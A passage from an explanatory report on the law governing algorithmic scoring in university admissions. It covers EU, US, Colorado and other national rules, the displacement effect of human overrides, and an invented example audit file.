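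### Dates in force in December 2026

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for admissions systems and the other uses on the same list. Lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the expected year for the Act to take full effect.

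Universities will have longer to comply for systems already in use when the duties start, because the Act will cover those systems only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which probably include those at state universities, must still comply by 2 August 2030, but a private university could in principle keep using an old system indefinitely without complying. Many admissions models need retraining every year, and the Act doesn't settle whether retraining counts as a significant change of design. If it doesn't, a private university's model could produce quite different rankings by 2032 and still be exempt.

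The Act's right to an explanation applies only to high-risk systems. Lawmakers postponed the rule that defines those systems, but not the right itself, so an applicant refused this winter probably can't use the right.

The Act also already requires universities to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, although the European Union weakened this duty in July and no longer expects them to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. It already allows them to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from outsiders and delete it afterwards.

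This removes one obstacle to the group comparisons that the Dutch student finance agency couldn't make. But it doesn't require a university to make them, and a university that has never recorded ethnic origin still has no such data to compare.

### The SCHUFA ruling on decisive scores

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives European applicants the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A university's refusal would normally count as significant. The right has exceptions for explicit consent, contracts that require such a decision, and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two, applicants can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises such decisions must provide suitable safeguards.

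Because the rule covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a university could seemingly avoid it by having someone approve the list. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring agency. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but would not reveal the weights, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

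The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. The judges were concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would escape Article 22, and the lender couldn't explain a score it had not calculated.

The case was about loans, but the reasoning also applies to admissions. Suppose a company scores 10,000 applicants and a university refuses everyone ranked below 3,000th without opening their files. The score decides those 7,000 cases, so the company could be answerable under Article 22 alongside the university. The argument for holding the company answerable is much weaker if staff read every file and often depart from the ranking. A trial like the one by Lee, Alvero and colleagues could help show how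 closely staff follow the score. The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

In February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court ruled that a person subject to such a decision is entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula alone is not enough. The agency can meet this duty by telling her how far different data would have changed the result, much as Collier did at St George's. If the agency claims a trade secret, a court or data protection authority must see the information and weigh the agency's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access.

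### Civil rights law in the United States

The United States has no federal law on admissions software, so older civil rights laws apply. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which covers nearly every college. Since the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling, it also bars the use of race as an input to admissions software. Regulations under Title VI extend the ban to discrimination "through contractual or other arrangements", so a college can't avoid it by buying applicant rankings from somebody else.

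Title IX bars sex discrimination but does not apply to undergraduate admissions at private colleges, so these colleges can use a model that favours men without breaking Title IX. Separate laws protect disabled applicants.

A model that uses none of these attributes can still disadvantage a group, which lawyers call disparate impact. Such a model is much harder to challenge. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI and must prove intentional discrimination. That left enforcement to federal agencies, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give disparate impact low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations.

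An applicant who suspected that a model had lowered her score because of her postcode would therefore have little chance in federal court unless she could show that the college intended this. Supporters of the change argue that disparate-impact rules push institutions to balance their numbers by race, which can itself be unlawful. But a model has no intentions, and it can make large errors without anyone at the college knowing.

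### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado has an AI law that specifically mentions education. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed the law on 14 May 2026, replacing a broader one on high-risk AI. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that materially influences a decision about "education enrollment or an education opportunity". Ranking or scoring applicants counts if it affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. A tool that only summarises files for a human reader does not count. An institution must give notice that it uses such technology. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must describe the technology's role and explain how to ask for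 more information. The applicant can correct wrong data and ask for a review by a trained person who has the power to change the decision.

The law can also cover prices. A worse offer counts as an adverse outcome if it is likely to prevent someone from taking the opportunity and similar people got better terms. If software offers the poorer of two equally qualified students a smaller discount, she might have a case. But she would have to learn what the other student got, and the law doesn't require a college to tell her.

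Several limits weaken these rights:

- Human review is due only "to the extent commercially reasonable".
- The right to correct data doesn't extend to predictions or scores.
- Institutions can withhold trade secrets, though they must tell the applicant that they have done so.
- Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and must usually allow 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, enough for less than half of one employee's time.

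EPIC, an American privacy group, criticises the lack of a right to sue and the many exemptions.

Another weakness is that the law may not protect refused applicants. Colleges can meet these duties through their existing procedures under FERPA, the federal law on student records, but FERPA gives rights only to people who have attended the institution. A college could argue that these procedures are enough even though they exclude refused applicants, the people most likely to need a review. The attorney general must adopt rules under the law by 1 January 2027, and these could close the gap.

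In Colorado, if an admissions model leads to unlawful discrimination under state law, the court divides the fault between the model's supplier and its user. A contract generally can't shift either one's share to the other.

California's privacy regulations also explicitly cover admission to academic programmes and require compliance from 1 January 2027. But they apply only to for-profit businesses, so they exclude public universities and most private ones.

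### The request to the Government Accountability Office

The US Congress has so far only asked questions about colleges' use of AI. On 7 September 2026 Tim Walberg, the Republican chairman of the House Committee on Education and Workforce, wrote to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). He asked how, and how widely, colleges use AI in admissions and in choosing scholarship recipients, and how they check that its outputs are accurate and impartial. He also asked how colleges deal with applicants' own use of AI, and how well those efforts work.

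In his letter, Walberg mentions reports that some colleges use AI to make final admissions decisions, or are considering it, but he cites none of them. If GAO found such a college, the finding would contradict what universities have said publicly. Walberg did not ask whether applicants can find out about a model or appeal its results, so GAO could answer all his questions without covering either.

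*House Ed Committee Investigates How AI Affects College Admissions* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Walberg as hoping the work will help "determine whether Congress should act". As of early December 2026, GAO does not seem to have announced that it had begun the work. Its reports often take a year or more, so colleges will probably admit at least one more class before it publishes any findings.

### The United Kingdom, Kenya, Brazil and South Korea

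Several other countries give people rights over automated decisions through data protection law. None of the laws in the table was written for admissions.

| Country and law | Decisions covered | What an applicant can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom: UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the decision |
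| Kenya: Data Protection Act 2019, section 35 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Written notice, then reconsideration or a new decision that isn't solely automated |
| Brazil: General Data Protection Law, Article 20 | Solely automated decisions that affect a person's interests | A review, and clear information about the criteria |
| South Korea: Personal Information Protection Act, Article 37-2 | Fully automated decisions | An explanation, and in some cases the right to refuse the decision |

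How each of the four laws applies depends on how much a person took part in the decision, which applicants can't see. The British law, which Parliament rewrote in 2025, is the clearest about this. Human involvement has to be meaningful, and anyone assessing this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Approving 7,000 refusals in an afternoon would probably not count as meaningful involvement.

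The Equality Act 2010 also bars British universities from discriminating in admissions, and it requires public bodies, including most universities, to consider how their policies affect different groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had broken this second duty by using facial recognition software without checking whether it was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but the judges did not accept that as an excuse. A university that relied on a supplier's assurance of fairness could break the duty in the same way.

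Kenya's section 35 could help students placed in the wrong funding band if no official looked at their cases. The government could rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law, but that law would also have to contain suitable safeguards. In Brazil, another computer program can review an automated decision, because the president vetoed a requirement for a human reviewer in 2019. However, if an institution cites commercial secrecy to withhold its criteria, the national data protection authority can audit it for discrimination, which could help an applicant more than a second automated score.

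South Korea also has a general AI law, in force since January 2026. It lists the assessment of pupils up to secondary school as a high-impact use but doesn't name university admission. A broader category covers judgements that seriously affect people's rights, such as hiring and lending decisions, and might include admissions.

### Raising one applicant displaces another

Most of these laws rely on a person who can overrule the software. This works best when one decision doesn't affect another. A judge who releases a defendant against a model's recommendation doesn't have to jail somebody else. But if a university has 1,000 places, an admissions officer who moves up the applicant ranked 1,050th takes a place from the one ranked 1,000th, whose file she may never have opened.

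An invented example shows the drawback. Suppose the model gives everyone near the cut-off a 60% chance of finishing a degree. One in five of these applicants has an outstanding letter of recommendation, which the model can't process, and a true chance of 80%, while the rest have a true chance of 55%. The officer reads the 100 files just below the cut-off, finds 20 outstanding letters and gives those applicants places. The applicants ranked 981st to 1,000th lose theirs.

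| Files read | Places taken by applicants with outstanding letters | Expected graduates from the last 100 places |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20, by chance | 60 |
| 100 below the cut-off | 36 | 64 |
| 100 on each side | 40 | 65 |

Overrides based on reading only the files below the cut-off produce four more graduates, but about four of the 20 applicants who lost their places had letters just as good as those of the people who replaced them. To treat both sides alike, the officer has to read another 100 files, which takes 33 hours at 20 minutes each and adds only one expected graduate. An office that counts graduates may decide this isn't worth the time, though the four applicants would have reason to object if they knew.

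The AI Act requires that a person be able to override a high-risk system, and Colorado requires the reviewer to consider the evidence in the case. An admissions officer can do both for the applicant she moves up without looking at the one she moves down, who probably wouldn't know about the override. Overrides also favour people who ask for them, such as families who know that a review is possible.

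The override rate that Nielsen and colleagues borrowed from bail cases may not suit admissions. Staff might override the model less often because they can see that another applicant would lose out, or more often because they never have to face that applicant.

A university can make the process fairer by reading the applications of everyone in a band around the cut-off before it makes any offers. It can also hold back some places for later appeals. If it holds back 20 of the 1,000 places, the automatic cut-off moves up to 980th, and the next applicants on the list compete with successful appellants for those 20. The drawback is that some of these applicants will wait weeks for an answer and go elsewhere.

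### A worked audit file

A regulator can check any of this only if the university has kept the evidence. Data protection authorities in the EU can already demand much of it, and the authorities that enforce the AI Act can request technical documentation once the Act's duties apply. Under the EU's July amendments, equality bodies can obtain documents through those authorities, which can request them from the supplier or the university. No single law requires the whole file below.

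The file belongs to the hypothetical university with 10,000 applicants, and for simplicity everyone it admits enrols. Its entries are invented.

| Stage | Evidence to keep | Entry in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The outcomes considered and the reason for the choice | Completion of a degree, because staff doubted past admission decisions |
| Training data | Years covered and people left out | 40,000 past applicants, with outcomes for only the 4,000 who enrolled |
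| Inputs | A reason for each, and tests for proxies | Postcode removed because it revealed ethnic origin |
| Accuracy | A test on a later intake, at the cut-off in use | 55% of the lowest-ranked tenth completed, compared with 80% of all 1,000 students |
| Stability | Results from retrained models | At least 975 of 1,000 models chose 640 of the 1,000 top-ranked applicants |
| Group errors | Numbers of people as well as rates | The model wrongly predicted failure for 48 of 240 low-income graduates (20%) and 56 of 560 others (10%) |
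| Versions | Date and reason for every change | The supplier updated the model on 12 January, halfway through the cycle |
| Human review | Reading times, and both people affected by each override | Staff raised 40 applicants and displaced 40, after reading 12 of the displaced applicants' files |
| Aid offers | The purpose of each award, and amounts by family income | Software recommended discounts only; a committee chose merit scholars |
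| Explanations | The public notice and a sample of refusal letters | Letters gave the applicant's data and the cut-off score, but the supplier withheld the weights |
| Appeals | Numbers, results, timing and who appealed | 180 appeals, 9 successful; 18 came from low-income applicants, who received 30% of refusals |

The supplier holds some of this evidence, so the university should secure access to it in the contract before paying. It should also keep the file for longer than the law requires. Colorado's minimum is three years from the decision, but a four-year student will not have graduated by then, and if the university has already deleted its predictions, nobody can check them against students' final results.

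A regulator reading this file would probably start with the January update, because the university may have ranked some applicants with one model and some with another. It could ask the university to rescore all applicants with both versions and count how many results change. It would probably then examine the cases of the 28 applicants who lost places although nobody had read their files.

Low-income applicants received 30% of refusals but made only 10% of appeals. It is more likely that they didn't know they could appeal, or didn't expect it to work, than that they had less to complain about. Among students who went on to graduate, the model had wrongly predicted failure twice as often for those from low-income families. The regulator could find out why so few appealed by asking a sample of low-income applicants.
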